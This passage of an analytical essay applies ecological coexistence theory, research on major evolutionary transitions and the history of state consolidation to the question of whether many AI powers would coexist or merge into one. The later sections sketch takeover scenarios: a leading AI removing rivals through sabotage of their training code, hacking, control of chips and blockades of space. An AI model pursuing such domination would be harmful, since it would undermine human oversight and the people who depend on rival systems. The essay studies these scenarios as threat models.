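Niche overlap runs from 0, when two species share no resources, to 1, when they use all resources in the same proportions. Fitness here means how well a species does overall in a particular place. Chesson calculates it as the most the species could gather minus what it needs to maintain itself, all divided by how sensitive its growth is to shortages. A species that gathers less can therefore be fitter if it also needs less.

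If ρ is 0.6, then 1/ρ is about 1.67, so a species has to be about 67 per cent fitter than its rival to exclude it. If ρ is 0.95, an advantage of about 5 per cent is enough. The table shows the sizes at which the two populations settle if each species would reach 100 on its own.

| Fitness of species 1 relative to species 2 | Overlap of 0.6 | Overlap of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 and 62 | 51 and 51 |
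| 1.04 | 66 and 59 | 89 and 12 |
| 1.5 | 94 and 16 | 100 and 0 |
| 1.7 | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 |

Coexistence can be very unequal, as the third row shows. A species six times as common as its rival may still be unable to drive it to extinction.

Johnson and Williams (2020), in *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species*, grew sea blush, a wildflower native to western North America, in pots with corn salad, a close relative from Eurasia. They found high niche overlap, with no difference that could stabilise the pair. Sea blush was also fitter, so their model predicted that it would exclude corn salad in both wet and dry soil. In the wild, the two plants seldom grow next to each other, but they persist in the same meadows, probably because conditions vary between patches.

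According to *Methods for calculating coexistence mechanisms* (2022), the condition applies only to two species whose dynamics resemble the Lotka-Volterra equations. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) argues that the name "average fitness ratio" is misleading, since the quantity is mostly what remains once ρ has been separated out.

It also doesn't show how fast the weaker species declines. At an overlap of 0.6 and a fitness ratio of 1.7, that species eventually dies out, but when rare it shrinks at only 0.02 times its natural growth rate. If that rate is 1 per year, its population halves every 35 years. With a fitness ratio of 3, it would halve in about ten months. *Theoretical community ecology*, a page from an ecology group at Technion in Israel, argues that similar competitive strength often prolongs coexistence more than differences in resource use do.

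### What keeps ecosystems diverse

Niche differences help maintain species diversity in the field as well as in mathematical models. In *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity*, Levine and HilleRisLambers (2009) studied annual plants whose growth rates differed so much that a few species would soon have taken over without niche differences. After two generations, diversity was more than 50 per cent higher in communities that kept their niche differences than in those that changed as if they had none. Species' populations also grew faster when the experimenters made them rare.

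The simplest niche difference is specialisation on different resources, and the best evidence for it comes from an experiment that left almost no room for it. In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* and kept them in as simple an environment as possible. Every day, researchers move about 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask containing a little glucose. The populations had passed 75,000 generations by the time of Lenski's *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*. Exclusion should be at its strongest in these conditions, because the bacteria in each population share one flask and are given only one sugar.

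After about 6,000 generations, one population split into two types. One grows faster on glucose. The other survives better once the glucose has gone, and lives partly on acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose. The faster type created the opening for the other, because the more glucose it consumed, the more acetate there was. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports that the two types have coexisted for more than 14,000 generations, and that no third type has replaced them both. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* (Ascensao, Wetmore and colleagues, 2023) reports that nine of the twelve populations developed two lineages that lasted together for tens of thousands of generations.

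Coexistence may not last. In another of Lenski's populations, two lineages coexisted for over 6,000 generations until one accumulated enough useful mutations to drive the other extinct. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, tested strains carrying one or two mutations from early in the experiment. In about three-quarters of the contests, a strain's advantage shrank as it became more common. One reason is that a faster strain uses up the sugar sooner when it is in the majority, so it has less time to benefit from its speed. Stable coexistence requires the advantage to reverse, not just shrink, and it clearly reversed in only two pairs.

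Predators and diseases can also keep a species from taking over. Robert Bagchi and colleagues showed this in 2014 in a rainforest in Belize. They sprayed some plots of seeds and young seedlings with fungicide, and the seedlings that came up there were less diverse than in untreated plots. Seedlings did worse where seeds of their own species were dense, the more so for species with the most seeds, and killing the fungi weakened this effect. A fungus that attacks one species spreads easily where that species is common, so being common is a disadvantage. (Insecticide changed which species came up but not how diverse they were.)

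Enemies such as predators help species coexist only if they affect each species differently. Chesson shows that a predator that attacks two species in the same way increases their niche overlap, because each species feeds the predator that eats the other. If predation matters more than food, the two species may struggle to coexist even if they eat quite different things.

Changing conditions can let species coexist when they would otherwise be too similar. Starting in the 1930s, researchers in Kansas mapped every plant in small plots of prairie every year for more than three decades. Adler, HilleRisLambers and colleagues (2006), in *Climate variability has a stabilizing effect on the coexistence of prairie grasses*, used the maps to simulate how three common grasses would grow if they were rare. Two of the three declined under constant average conditions, but all three grew under the variation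 that had actually occurred. The grasses had good years at different times, and each faced the most competition in its own good years. A common grass was therefore crowded by its own kind in its best years, while a rare one was not, and both lived long enough to get through the bad years. But when Adler (2009) repeated the exercise elsewhere, in *Weak effect of climate variability on coexistence in a sagebrush steppe community*, varying weather had no consistent stabilising effect.

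The last mechanism, cyclic dominance, works like rock, paper, scissors. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, describes the standard example, with three strains of *E. coli*. One makes a toxin, one is sensitive to it and one is resistant. The toxin-maker kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance slows growth, and the resistant strain outgrows the toxin-maker because making the toxin slows growth even more.

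Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew the three strains together in 2002. On plates, where cells only met their neighbours, patches of the strains kept displacing one another, and all three strains were still common when the experiment ended after a week, or about 66 generations. In shaken flasks, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels. To check whether the liquid was responsible, the researchers also grew the strains on plates but scrambled the pattern at each daily transfer, and again only the resistant strain lasted. So the cycle preserved diversity only when the competitors also stayed local.

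### A lake that lost its species

These mechanisms can fail quickly. Lake Victoria in East Africa had several hundred species of cichlids, mostly small fish, which lived at different depths and ate different foods. Many were found nowhere else. In the 1950s people introduced the Nile perch, a predator that can grow longer than a person, to improve the fishing. Its population grew rapidly in the 1980s, and around 200 cichlid species are thought to have disappeared, although heavy fishing and increasingly murky water also contributed.

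The perch stayed abundant as the cichlids declined because it switched to eating shrimps and its own young. A predator that depended on the cichlids would have declined with them, giving the survivors some relief. The cichlids' specialisations protected them from one another, but did little against a newcomer that could eat nearly all of them. Even so, the lake did not end up with a single species. Some cichlids survived, and a few recovered once fishing had reduced perch numbers.

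### Niche overlap among AI systems

An AI developer has something like a niche, made up of the chips, electricity, staff, data and customers it needs. Nobody seems to have measured how much the leading developers' niches overlap, but it is possible to identify what would increase or reduce the overlap.

General-purpose AI systems compete more directly than specialized ones. A translation program and a program for reading X-rays have different customers, but two general models can each do both jobs, so their developers compete for all the same customers. The developers also need the same advanced chips and large amounts of electricity. An online service can reach customers almost anywhere, so in this respect the AI market is more like the shaken flask than the plate.

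National borders, regulation, secrecy and specialised data all reduce the overlap between competing AI systems. A government may refuse to let a foreign model handle its military planning. A hospital may be allowed to use only systems that keep patient records on its own computers. A company with decades of private engineering data can train a model that outsiders cannot match for its engineering work.

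Chesson's measure of overlap, ρ, shows how these forces combine. In the simplest case, where all the resources are equally important, ρ is calculated by multiplying the two competitors' use of each resource, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the square root of the sum of the squares of one competitor's use and by the same quantity for the other. If two developers each draw 3 units of income from a shared world market and 4 units from a home market closed to the other, ρ is (3 × 3)/(5 × 5), or 0.36, and one developer would have to be 2.8 times fitter to exclude the other.

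But if they also buy their chips from the same supplier, and each uses 5 units, ρ is (9 + 25)/50, or 0.68, and a developer that is about 1.5 times fitter will win. In Chesson's full formula, resources that renew slowly count for more. If chips count double because new factories take years to build, ρ rises to 0.79 and being 1.27 times fitter is enough to win. Protected customers are therefore a weaker safeguard if everyone depends on one scarce input, and separate chip supplies would do a lot to help rivals coexist.

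These figures are invented, and the model assumes that a competitor's growth slows as it gets larger. This may not be true of AI developers, since more users can bring in more data and lower costs, and growth that favours the largest makes coexistence less likely. The developer that leads on benchmarks may also not be the fittest, because by Chesson's definition a developer with a slightly worse model and much lower costs could be fitter. Good years may come at different times for different developers, as they do for the prairie grasses, but a grass can survive a drought more easily than a company can survive a year without funding.

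Fleets of agents that run the same model for the same kind of customer are an extreme case. Their overlap is close to 1, but so is their fitness ratio, so no fleet has an advantage that would let it displace the others. Ecologists call this *neutral*. Each competitor's share changes at random and some disappear by chance, but diversity lasts as long as new ones keep arriving. A market with few barriers to entry could contain many interchangeable fleets for a long time, until one owner found an advantage that the others could not copy.

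### Competitors that plan

The analogy is weakest on intentions, because an AI system, or the people who run one, could work out what was keeping a rival alive and remove it. The perch did not set out to destroy the cichlids, and the bacteria that lived on glucose could not have decided to stop producing acetate.

Suppose an AI developer is 1.2 times as fit as its rival and their overlap is 0.6. It cannot exclude the rival, because it would need a ratio of 1.67. But it might raise the overlap by buying the company that supplies the rival's specialised data, lobbying for international rules that open the rival's home market, or signing contracts for the chips that the rival was going to use. If the overlap reaches 0.85, the threshold falls to 1.18 and the developer excludes the rival without becoming any fitter. It could also sabotage the rival directly, as the toxin-making bacteria do. So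 measuring today's overlap could not show that several AI powers would last if one of them could change that overlap.

Removing a rival can also backfire. In Kerr's flasks, the toxin-maker wiped out the sensitive strain, which was the only one that could outgrow the resistant strain. The resistant strain then displaced the toxin-maker. An AI system might foresee this and deal with its rivals in a different order, but its rivals can plan too. Unlike cichlids, they can find a second chip supplier, keep their data secret or form a coalition against the leader.

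## Are human societies a half-finished transition?

Humans are the best example we have of competitors that plan. They have plotted against rivals throughout recorded history, and they also cooperate with millions of strangers. Some researchers think that human societies are partway through the kind of transition that turned insect colonies into individuals. If so, human societies are the convergence argument's only precedent among intelligent agents. If not, they show that intelligent agents can cooperate on a huge scale and remain separate.

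### Signs of a new individual

*Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) compared human history with earlier transitions, in which groups grew much larger and their members specialised and lost the ability to survive and reproduce outside the group. Over 12,000 years, the largest society grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Hunter-gatherer bands had perhaps two to four roles. The first cities, in Mesopotamia more than 5,000 years ago, had over ten occupations. Ancient Egypt had over 60, the Roman Empire had several hundred, and one official list for the United States now has 5,412.

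Carmel thinks the first cities also made people nearly inseparable from society. A few members of a band could leave and found another, because each had most of the necessary skills, but a weaver and a clerk could not. Carmel infers this from the growth of specialisation, because there are no data on how often people broke away in the distant past. This dependence is also looser than a cell's dependence on its body, since a weaver who leaves one city can work in another.

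Dependence alone does not unite a group whose members exploit one another. In Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022), the biologist David Sloan Wilson argues that our ancestors dealt with this problem early. Most primates compete too fiercely within their groups to cooperate much, whereas most living hunter-gatherers guard their equality and resist anyone who tries to dominate them. One hypothesis is that early humans, who could throw far better than other primates, threw things at bullies as well as predators. Once nobody could gain much at the group's expense, competition between groups favoured language, teaching and other kinds of cooperation. Wilson accepts that the transition is incomplete and is happy to call human groups "crude superorganisms". However, living hunter-gatherers are an uncertain guide to the past. Carmel notes that prehistoric foragers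 also formed larger, unequal societies, especially in rich areas.

The economists Gowdy and Krall (2015), in *The economic origins of ultrasociality*, put the decisive change much later, at the start of farming. They call a species ultrasocial if it has a complex division of labour and city-states, and depends almost entirely on farming. Humans qualify, and so do some social insects, such as fungus-growing ants. In their account, groups outcompeted others of the same species if they managed food production well, divided labour more finely and gained from larger scale. Individuals lost autonomy in the process. In a later paper, *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, Krall asks whether the move to grain farming should count as an evolutionary transition.

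Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, make culture the driver. Culture here means everything people learn from one another, including language, norms and technology. It can change faster than genes, which they illustrate in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* with a standard formula from genetics. The rate at which a trait changes is

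*h*²*S*/*G*

where *h*² is the share of the trait's variation that is inherited, *S* is how far the individuals that others inherit from differ from the average, and *G* is the time between generations. If people pass on genes after 25 years and a farming technique after one, the technique changes 25 times as fast, other things being equal.

Culture also differs more between groups than genes do, because people conform to their neighbours and adopt signs of membership, so selection between groups has more variation to act on. As groups solve more of their members' problems, the members come to depend on them. For example, caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died, so natural selection no longer removes genes that make birth difficult. Daughters born this way are more likely to need the operation themselves, and so to depend on a society with surgeons.

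Waring and Wood propose two measures of how far the transition has gone. The first is the share of differences between people that culture explains, out of the total that culture and genes explain together. The second is the share of the variation in fitness that lies between groups. Suppose people in two equally large countries have an average of one and three surviving children, with a variance of 3 within each country. The variance between the countries is 1, so the second measure is 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4. Both measures would approach 1 in a completed transition. Waring and Wood think humans have recently entered the last of three stages, in which culture solves problems before genes can respond, but are still far from its end.

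The second measure has the same weakness as the between-group term in Price's equation. Fertile soil in a country would raise it as much as good institutions would, so a high value would not show that selection had shaped the country into a unit.

### Signs that it stalled or never began

The biologist Stephen Stearns asked in *Are we stalled part way through a major evolutionary transition* (2007) whether something had stopped the transition in humans. According to Waring and Wood, he pointed to migration, which makes groups genetically alike, and trade, which makes them depend on one another. Szathmáry thought human groups were too short-lived for a purely biological major transition, although he counts language as a transition in how information passes between generations. West and colleagues found that humans fail both of their tests for a new individual.

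Waring and Wood have a reasonable answer about migration. Newcomers can adopt local customs, so groups can stay culturally distinct while their genes mix. The answer works less well for trade, or for people who belong to several groups at once.

Overlapping groups are one of the four problems that the biologist Daniel McShea raises in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (2023). He starts from the point that selection can only turn a group into an individual if the group is already distinct, with members better connected to one another than to outsiders. A box of chocolates has parts inside a whole, but the parts disappear if the chocolates melt together. Similarly, people's connections run across groups, because families span villages and professions span countries. An army's chain of command does not solve this problem, since sergeants are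 not physically parts of captains. In colonies of marine animals, division of labour tends not to arise when the members are highly connected.

McShea's next reason is that most human societies probably leave no offspring, although some split or found colonies. Living things can succeed by lasting longer, growing or reproducing, but he holds that only selection through reproduction produces complex adaptations. A colony with a hundred offspring tries out many variations at once, whereas an empire that grows a hundredfold has far fewer chances to do so. Rainey made much the same point about companies.

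McShea also finds the human division of labour too easy to reverse. A liver cell never becomes a nerve cell, but a firefighter can become a pianist. Humans also have no equivalent of a queen. McShea argues that this matters because, in a model by Carl Simpson, a new colony that grows from a large random sample of its parent will probably inherit some defective members. A few specialised reproducers make this less likely and leave the other members free to specialise. Bryozoans, which are tiny colonial sea animals, have such reproducers and also have separate feeders and defenders. Corals have none of these specialists. Almost any small random group of humans would include women and could start a new society. Carmel's comparison supports McShea, since reproductive specialists appeared in groups of hundreds in earlier transitions but have not appeared in human societies of more than a billion.

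The last reason is that parts of a larger individual usually become simpler. The mitochondrion's ancestor lost most of its genes, and the cells that carry sap in plants have hardly any internal parts because neighbouring cells supply their needs. Human brains may have shrunk a little over the past few thousand years, but our bodies have not become simpler to anything like that extent. McShea thinks people are physically able to survive alone in the wild, which as far as we know none of our cells can do.

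McShea calls these judgments impressionistic and does not claim to have shown that no transition is under way. He concludes that either humans have not gone far towards becoming parts of a larger individual and are unlikely to go much further, or they have gone far, but by a route so different that the earlier transitions are a poor guide. In the second case, the missing signs would not count against a transition, but the convergence argument could not rely on cells and insects as precedents. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, their introduction to the collection containing McShea's paper, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) say that they put his paper last to emphasise how speculative the subject still is.

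Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, goes further, arguing that researchers have misapplied the theory. The theory explains how new individuals arise through selection among units that reproduce independently, and societies mostly do not reproduce that way. Nejad Kourki also cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argued that each forager community had only a few neighbours to compete with and that communities replaced one another slowly, yet people adapted quickly to new conditions. Something other than selection between groups must therefore have produced most of this adaptation.

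One way around the problem is to treat traditions as the units that merged. Davison and Michod (2023), in *Steps to individuality in biology and culture*, apply the stages of a transition to early humans' butchering of large animals, which combined traditions of finding stone, making tools, obtaining carcasses and cutting them up. Some of these traditions would have been useless without the others. Davison and Michod conclude that human culture has been through a transition. Nejad Kourki objects that a tradition is more like a trait than an organism. If so, integrating traditions does not make the people who practise them more integrated.

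### Cooperation that pays each person

Large societies may not need selection between groups. Krasnow (2016), replying to Gowdy and Krall in *Ultrasociality without group selection*, points out that people everywhere can recognise kin, spot chances to trade, form alliances and notice free riders. Foragers have these abilities too, so the abilities must be older than farming. When people with the same psychology took up farming in different places, they could have developed similar societies without selection between groups.

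Krasnow also rejects the hardships of farming as evidence for group selection. Gowdy and Krall had argued that farming made individual lives worse while benefiting the group. But natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, even if they make life worse. For example, we crave burgers that cause heart attacks, and group selection isn't needed to explain the craving. Sheskin, Lambert and Baumard (2016) suggest that large societies benefited individuals by offering a better market for cooperation. The commentary printed before Krasnow's adds that early farmers mostly worked small household plots and stored their own produce, even in a settlement as large as Çatalhöyük in Anatolia.

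Krasnow shows that group selection is not the only possible explanation, but he does not rule it out. If his explanation is right, there is one less reason to expect further fusion, because people who join a large society because they benefit from it have no reason to give up more independence than the benefits are worth.

### What would settle the dispute

The two sides would look for different evidence.

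| Researchers | What they would measure | What would indicate a transition |
|---|---|---|
| Carmel | New regulations, government departments, court cases between the state and individuals, and the effect of climate on population | The state controls more, provides more and wins more often, and climate matters less |
| Waring and Wood | Culture's share of the differences between people, and groups' share of the differences in fitness | Both shares approach 1 |
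| McShea | Who interacts with whom, how often societies found new ones, how permanent jobs are, and the number of parts in the human body | Clear boundaries, frequent reproduction, permanent specialists and lost parts |
| Nejad Kourki | Whether societies reproduce independently, and whether only some members have children | Societies form a reproducing population, and their members stop reproducing independently |

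All of Carmel's predictions could come true in a state that was only becoming richer and better organised, so they would not distinguish fusion from good administration. Nejad Kourki also worries that if people accept the prediction of growing control too readily, they may believe that complex societies inevitably take away freedom and stop defending it. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argued that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, managed without that degree of control from the top.

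The strongest evidence would be societies that regularly produced daughter societies like themselves, and whose members could no longer have children without the society's help. Waring and Wood predict more group control over reproduction, through medicine, laws and norms, but most people can still have children without any of these.

### Would AI systems be different?

Waring and Wood may be right, but people have lived in cities for more than 5,000 years and still have their own children and goals. Language, law and trade have let them gain enormously from cooperation without giving up either. In the convergence argument, easy communication and reliable agreements are reasons to expect a merger, but among humans they have mostly made merging unnecessary.

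Five thousand years is only about 200 human generations, so a defender of the argument can say that the process is merely slow. The more interesting reply is that humans never had the option of merging, because they live in separate bodies, reproduce as individuals and communicate slowly. AI systems need not have any of these limitations.

Individual reproduction is the most important of the three. Relatives in an insect colony conflict over whose offspring to raise, and people have similar reasons to favour their own children. A copy of an AI model usually has no offspring to favour, because its operator decides what to copy. This removes an obstacle to unity within one owner's fleet, but not the conflict between rival owners who use the same model.

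Separate bodies matter less to a transition than they seem to. AI agents can move between machines and share a memory, but by two of McShea's signs they are further from a transition than people are. A new instruction can turn a coding agent into a translator in seconds, whereas a firefighter needs years to become a pianist. Each copy of a general-purpose model also keeps all its abilities, however narrow its current job.

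Honeybees form a true superorganism even though the dances they use to share the location of food carry very little information. Humans exchange far more information but don't form one. Bees can trust the dance because they share an interest in the colony, but rivals with a faster connection could also deceive each other faster. Being able to inspect another system's goals would help more than a faster connection, if anyone learns how to do it reliably.

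Better communication could blur the boundaries between the groups that are supposed to merge. A company's agent might run on a second company's model in a third company's data centre, and deal mostly with other firms' agents. If such links became dense enough, the whole network might count as one entity, much as Carmel suggests that the global economy might be a single society. But a single network would have no rivals of its own kind, so competition between networks could not integrate it further. Its owners would have to do that by design or agreement.

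## Why there are still many states

Human societies have become larger and fewer, whether or not they are turning into individuals, and Bostrom extrapolates from that record to predict a singleton. The political scientist Rein Taagepera reports in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) that the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in 1978 that the world had under 200,000 independent political units around 9000 BC and 600,000 around 1000 BC. The number then fell, and Carneiro projected that it would reach one around AD 2300.

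Carneiro later became more cautious. In *From Autonomous Villages to the State* (2005), he estimated that the number of political units peaked at about half a million, mostly villages, around 1500 BC, and put the current number at 193. Larger units had absorbed villages faster than new ones formed. He still called the trend irresistible, but he thought a world state would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

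The later answer fits his figures better. A fall from 600,000 to 193 in three thousand years means the number halved about every 260 years, and at that rate it would reach one around the year 4000. To reach one by 2300, it would have to halve about every 40 years.

The number of states has risen since 1945. The United Nations had 51 members then and has 193 now. Some of the new members were old states that joined late, as Switzerland did in 2002, but most became independent when empires and federations broke up.

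### Three measures of political unity

A plain count treats Nauru and China alike. Taagepera instead calculates an *effective number* of states,

*N* = 1/(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

where each *s* is one state's share of the world's land or people. If one state has half the world's land and two others have a quarter each, the effective number is 2.7. Small states hardly affect the result, which helps, because historians know little about the small states of the distant past.

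Measured by land area, the effective number of polities 5,000 years ago was perhaps a million, a rough guess that assumes groups of about ten people each controlled 100 square kilometres. It fell to 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, and had risen to 24 by 1995. Measured by population, the number fell from about a thousand to 5 around AD 100, and since then it has gone up and down without a clear trend. It was about 5 again after 1800 and 15 in 1995.

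Population matters more here than land area, because what Bostrom means by supremacy is closer to ruling people than to ruling desert and tundra, which made up much of the British Empire. The territory of modern China held 37 per cent of humanity in 1800 and 21 per cent in 1995. India, now the most populous state, has less than 18 per cent. By population, the world was closer to having a single state in 1800 than it is today.

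Researchers who project the whole trend forward still predict a world state, but only in the distant future. *More People and Yet Fewer States* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) introduces a book that projects the effective number of states and the largest state's share of the world. *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (Peregrine, Ember and Ember, 2004) fits a curve to 12,000 years of evidence on political integration.

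| Forecast | What it projects | Date of a single state |
|---|---|---|
| Carneiro in 1978 | Number of independent units | 2300 |
| Taagepera | Effective number by area | 3800 |
| Taagepera | Effective number by population | 4300 |
| *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* | Effective numbers, combined with the largest state's shares | 4600 |
| *How Top States Have Become Larger* | The largest state's shares of land and people | 5000 |
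| Peregrine and colleagues | Political integration in 289 archaeological traditions | By 5000 |

The dates differ by up to 2,700 years, and there is reason to doubt that the trend will continue at all. Much of the fall in Carneiro's count came from states absorbing villages, and few independent villages remain. Taagepera adds that record-breaking empires often grew by taking over thinly populated land. States have now divided up nearly all such land, so any further growth has to come at another state's expense.

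The third measure is how deeply states cooperate. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* treats decolonisation as partly hiding the trend towards larger units. Its evidence is that each leading power has been bigger than the last, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans, and that international organisations have grown. Graber (2015), in *Is Political Evolution Over?*, suggests that voluntary federation has replaced conquest, because states gave up a little autonomy to join the League of Nations and then the United Nations. He found a strong statistical link between federation and population density, but from only eleven data points, and any two things that grew over the twentieth century would tend to show such a link.

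Even if cooperation is deepening, no one has acquired the final authority that a singleton needs. Five states can each veto any substantive resolution of the UN Security Council, and Britain was able to leave the European Union. Of the three measures, the number of political units best supports a long trend towards consolidation. The share of people living under the largest state gives very little support for such a trend over the past two thousand years, and cooperation could keep growing while many independent powers remain forever.

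### What stops the strongest state

A state's power declines with distance from home, because armies need supplies and orders take time to arrive. Suppose it loses 10 per cent of its remaining strength with every 100 kilometres, while a defender at home keeps all of its own. A state twice as strong as another could then conquer it from 600 kilometres away but not from 700.

Better administration can push this limit outwards. Taagepera finds that the largest states suddenly grew around 600 BC, when Persia set up relay stations for messages and learned to give governors real power without letting them become independent princes. China later divided each province's government among three officials who watched one another. The telegraph also extended the reach of nineteenth-century empires. Distance should matter much less for AI systems, which can send instructions around the world in a fraction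 of a second, though they would still have to get chips, machines and electricity to wherever they operated.

Conquered people also rebel. Carneiro describes Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia, whose paramount chief had left defeated chiefs in office for convenience. By 1560 one of them had stopped paying tribute, and Coosa had to ask Spanish soldiers for help. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia half a century later, avoided the problem by replacing lesser chiefs with his brothers, half-brothers and sons. An AI could go further and appoint copies of itself, if it could keep their goals the same. Human rulers never found a lasting solution. The median large state stayed above half its peak size for about 130 years, and Taagepera finds no change in that figure over five millennia.

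Whether a defeated group can leave matters too. Carneiro argues that in Amazonia, a village that lost a war could move and plant its crops elsewhere, so victories did not join villages into larger political units. In the river valleys of coastal Peru, with desert on both sides, the losers had nowhere to go and had to submit. Villages there became chiefdoms, and the chiefdoms became states. A defeated AI system might escape as a file, but it would then need chips to run on. If a few powers held nearly all the chips, it would have few places to go, more like a defeated village in coastal Peru than one in Amazonia.

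Defensive technology can protect even people who cannot flee. In early modern Europe, thick, low fortresses that could withstand cannon fire made sieges slow and expensive, and helped the Dutch resist a much larger Spanish empire. Nuclear weapons now allow a weak state to do terrible damage to a strong one.

Since 1945 there has also been a norm against taking territory by force. The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, reviewing Taagepera and Nemčok's book, criticizes it for omitting this norm. No large state has grown substantially since 1945, apart from a few mergers, and he thinks further splits are more likely than large expansions.

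### Balancing, and how Qin defeated it

Weaker states can also combine against the strongest, which political scientists call *balancing*. The usual theory is that a state that threatens to dominate the others frightens them into an alliance, so no state ever succeeds. The standard example is modern Europe, where Louis XIV and Napoleon both faced large coalitions.

The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Rome ruled most of Europe's people and that no later state came close for long. China, by contrast, repeatedly broke up and reunified. Scheidel attributes the difference partly to geography. Mountains and seas divide Europe, whereas northern China has one great plain, and the threat of horsemen from the steppe encouraged large states there. Institutions also mattered, because taxation decayed in western Europe after Rome fell, leaving kings dependent on warriors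 who held their own land, while rulers in China kept more of the old census and tax system. If he is right, Europe was divided long before the famous coalitions helped to keep it that way.

Before its first unification, China looked much like Europe. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* compares the two, starting its account of China in 656 BC, when several Chinese states allied to stop the southern state of Chu. For the next three centuries, one state after another tried to dominate and failed. In 356 BC Qin, a weak state in the far west, began to reform. It gave land to its registered men, taxed them heavily and conscripted them. It also rewarded victory with land and honours, and built an administration that reached individual households.

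From then until 221 BC, Qin started 51 wars involving great powers, and its rivals responded with an alliance only eight times. Three of those alliances defeated it, but never decisively. Qin won 47 of the 51 wars and ended up ruling all of China.

Hui gives several reasons why the others did not unite in time:

- They were busy attacking one another, in 27 of the period's 95 great-power wars.
- They could not tell who the main threat was. Qi, in the east, looked at least as dangerous until an alliance crushed it in 284 BC, which removed Qin's strongest rival.
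- Qin took nearby land first and used it as a base, which reduced the cost of distance.
- It lied and bribed. In 312 BC it promised Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) for abandoning its ally Qi, and then handed over six. In 247 BC, after an alliance had beaten it, Qin paid officials to spread a rumour that the alliance's commander wanted his king's throne. The king dismissed him and the alliance collapsed.

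Hui argues that European rulers who wanted to dominate tended to hire mercenaries, borrow money and sell public offices. These measures raised armies quickly but weakened the state, so conquest was harder to sustain.

China was not a strange exception. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, brought together eight studies of systems outside modern Europe, including Assyria, ancient India, Rome and the Americas before and after Columbus. They concluded that much of the conventional wisdom about balancing does not survive this evidence. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, reported from the same project that balancing often failed and that the systems had no general tendency towards balance. Balancing is therefore something rivals sometimes manage, and one can't rely on it as a law. (None of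 the winners ruled the world, however, and Qin's own dynasty fell within fifteen years of unifying China.)

### A coalition against the leading AI

Millidge thinks similar politics would probably keep several AI powers in existence. He compares them to players in strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which more land brings more people and science, which in turn bring more land. A good player's lead grows until computer-controlled opponents can't stop it, but human opponents usually prevent this by joining forces when they see it coming. In his experience, games between people often settle into two evenly matched alliances. If several advanced AIs emerged at about the same time, he would expect a fairly stable oligopoly, unless one of them gained a decisive strategic advantage early.

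Suppose four AI powers have 35, 25, 20 and 20 per cent of the total strength, and that the stronger side always wins. The leader can beat any one rival but loses to any two that combine, since even the smallest pair has 40 per cent. All three together have 65 per cent, so they could waste more than 40 per cent of their strength through poor coordination and still win.

It is less certain that they would combine. Suppose the winners divide everything in proportion to their strength. If one of the powers with 20 joins the leader's other two rivals, it gets 20/65 of the total, or 31 per cent. If it joins the leader, they win by 55 to 45 and it gets 20/55, or 36 per cent, so on these figures it should defect.

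But it would then be alone with a partner that has 64 per cent and could take the rest. If it sided with the other two rivals instead, they would end up with 38 and 31 per cent, and it could again help to restrain whichever became too strong. Joining the leader makes sense only if the leader's promises are reliable, and Qin broke its promises to Chu. Better ways for AI systems to verify one another's commitments could therefore help or hinder balancing, because they would help rivals to form an alliance but would also let a leader make offers that its rivals could safely accept.

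The leader could grow too fast for its rivals to form a coalition in time, even if they all wanted to join. If the leader's strength doubled every six months and its rivals' every year, it would be stronger than all three combined in about eleven months. If everything went ten times faster, the rivals would have about a month to unite. That might be enough for AI systems negotiating directly, but probably not for governments that needed to debate a treaty first.

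To win by surprise attack, the leader would have to destroy two rivals before the others reacted, or take over one and use its resources, which would give it at least 55. Destroying only the second-largest power would leave it with 35 against 40. Computer intrusion makes either route more plausible than it was for ancient armies, because one flaw might open several rivals' systems at once. Millidge also mentions quieter sabotage, such as planting small errors in a competitor's training code. The victims might blame their slow progress on bad luck and see no reason to form an alliance.

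The leader might not need to fight if it controlled something all the others depended on. A power that controlled the supply of advanced chips could cut off its rivals and let their hardware age while its own share grew. The rivals would have good reason to act together before then, but they would need their own factories or a way to threaten the leader's.

Access to space might be an even more important bottleneck. Millidge suggests that distant regions would be very hard to conquer once an AI had settled them, so an AI that could prevent its rivals from launching spacecraft might eventually hold most of the reachable universe, even if those rivals survived on Earth. But it would have to keep up the blockade for thousands of years, perhaps millions, and its rivals could unite against it at any time.

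## Transitions that were reversed or broke down

If one power absorbed its rivals, the union would still have to last. Some lineages have lost what they gained from a major transition, while others have stayed united for more than 65 million years. Comparing them helps show how permanent a merger of AI systems would be.

### Back to single cells

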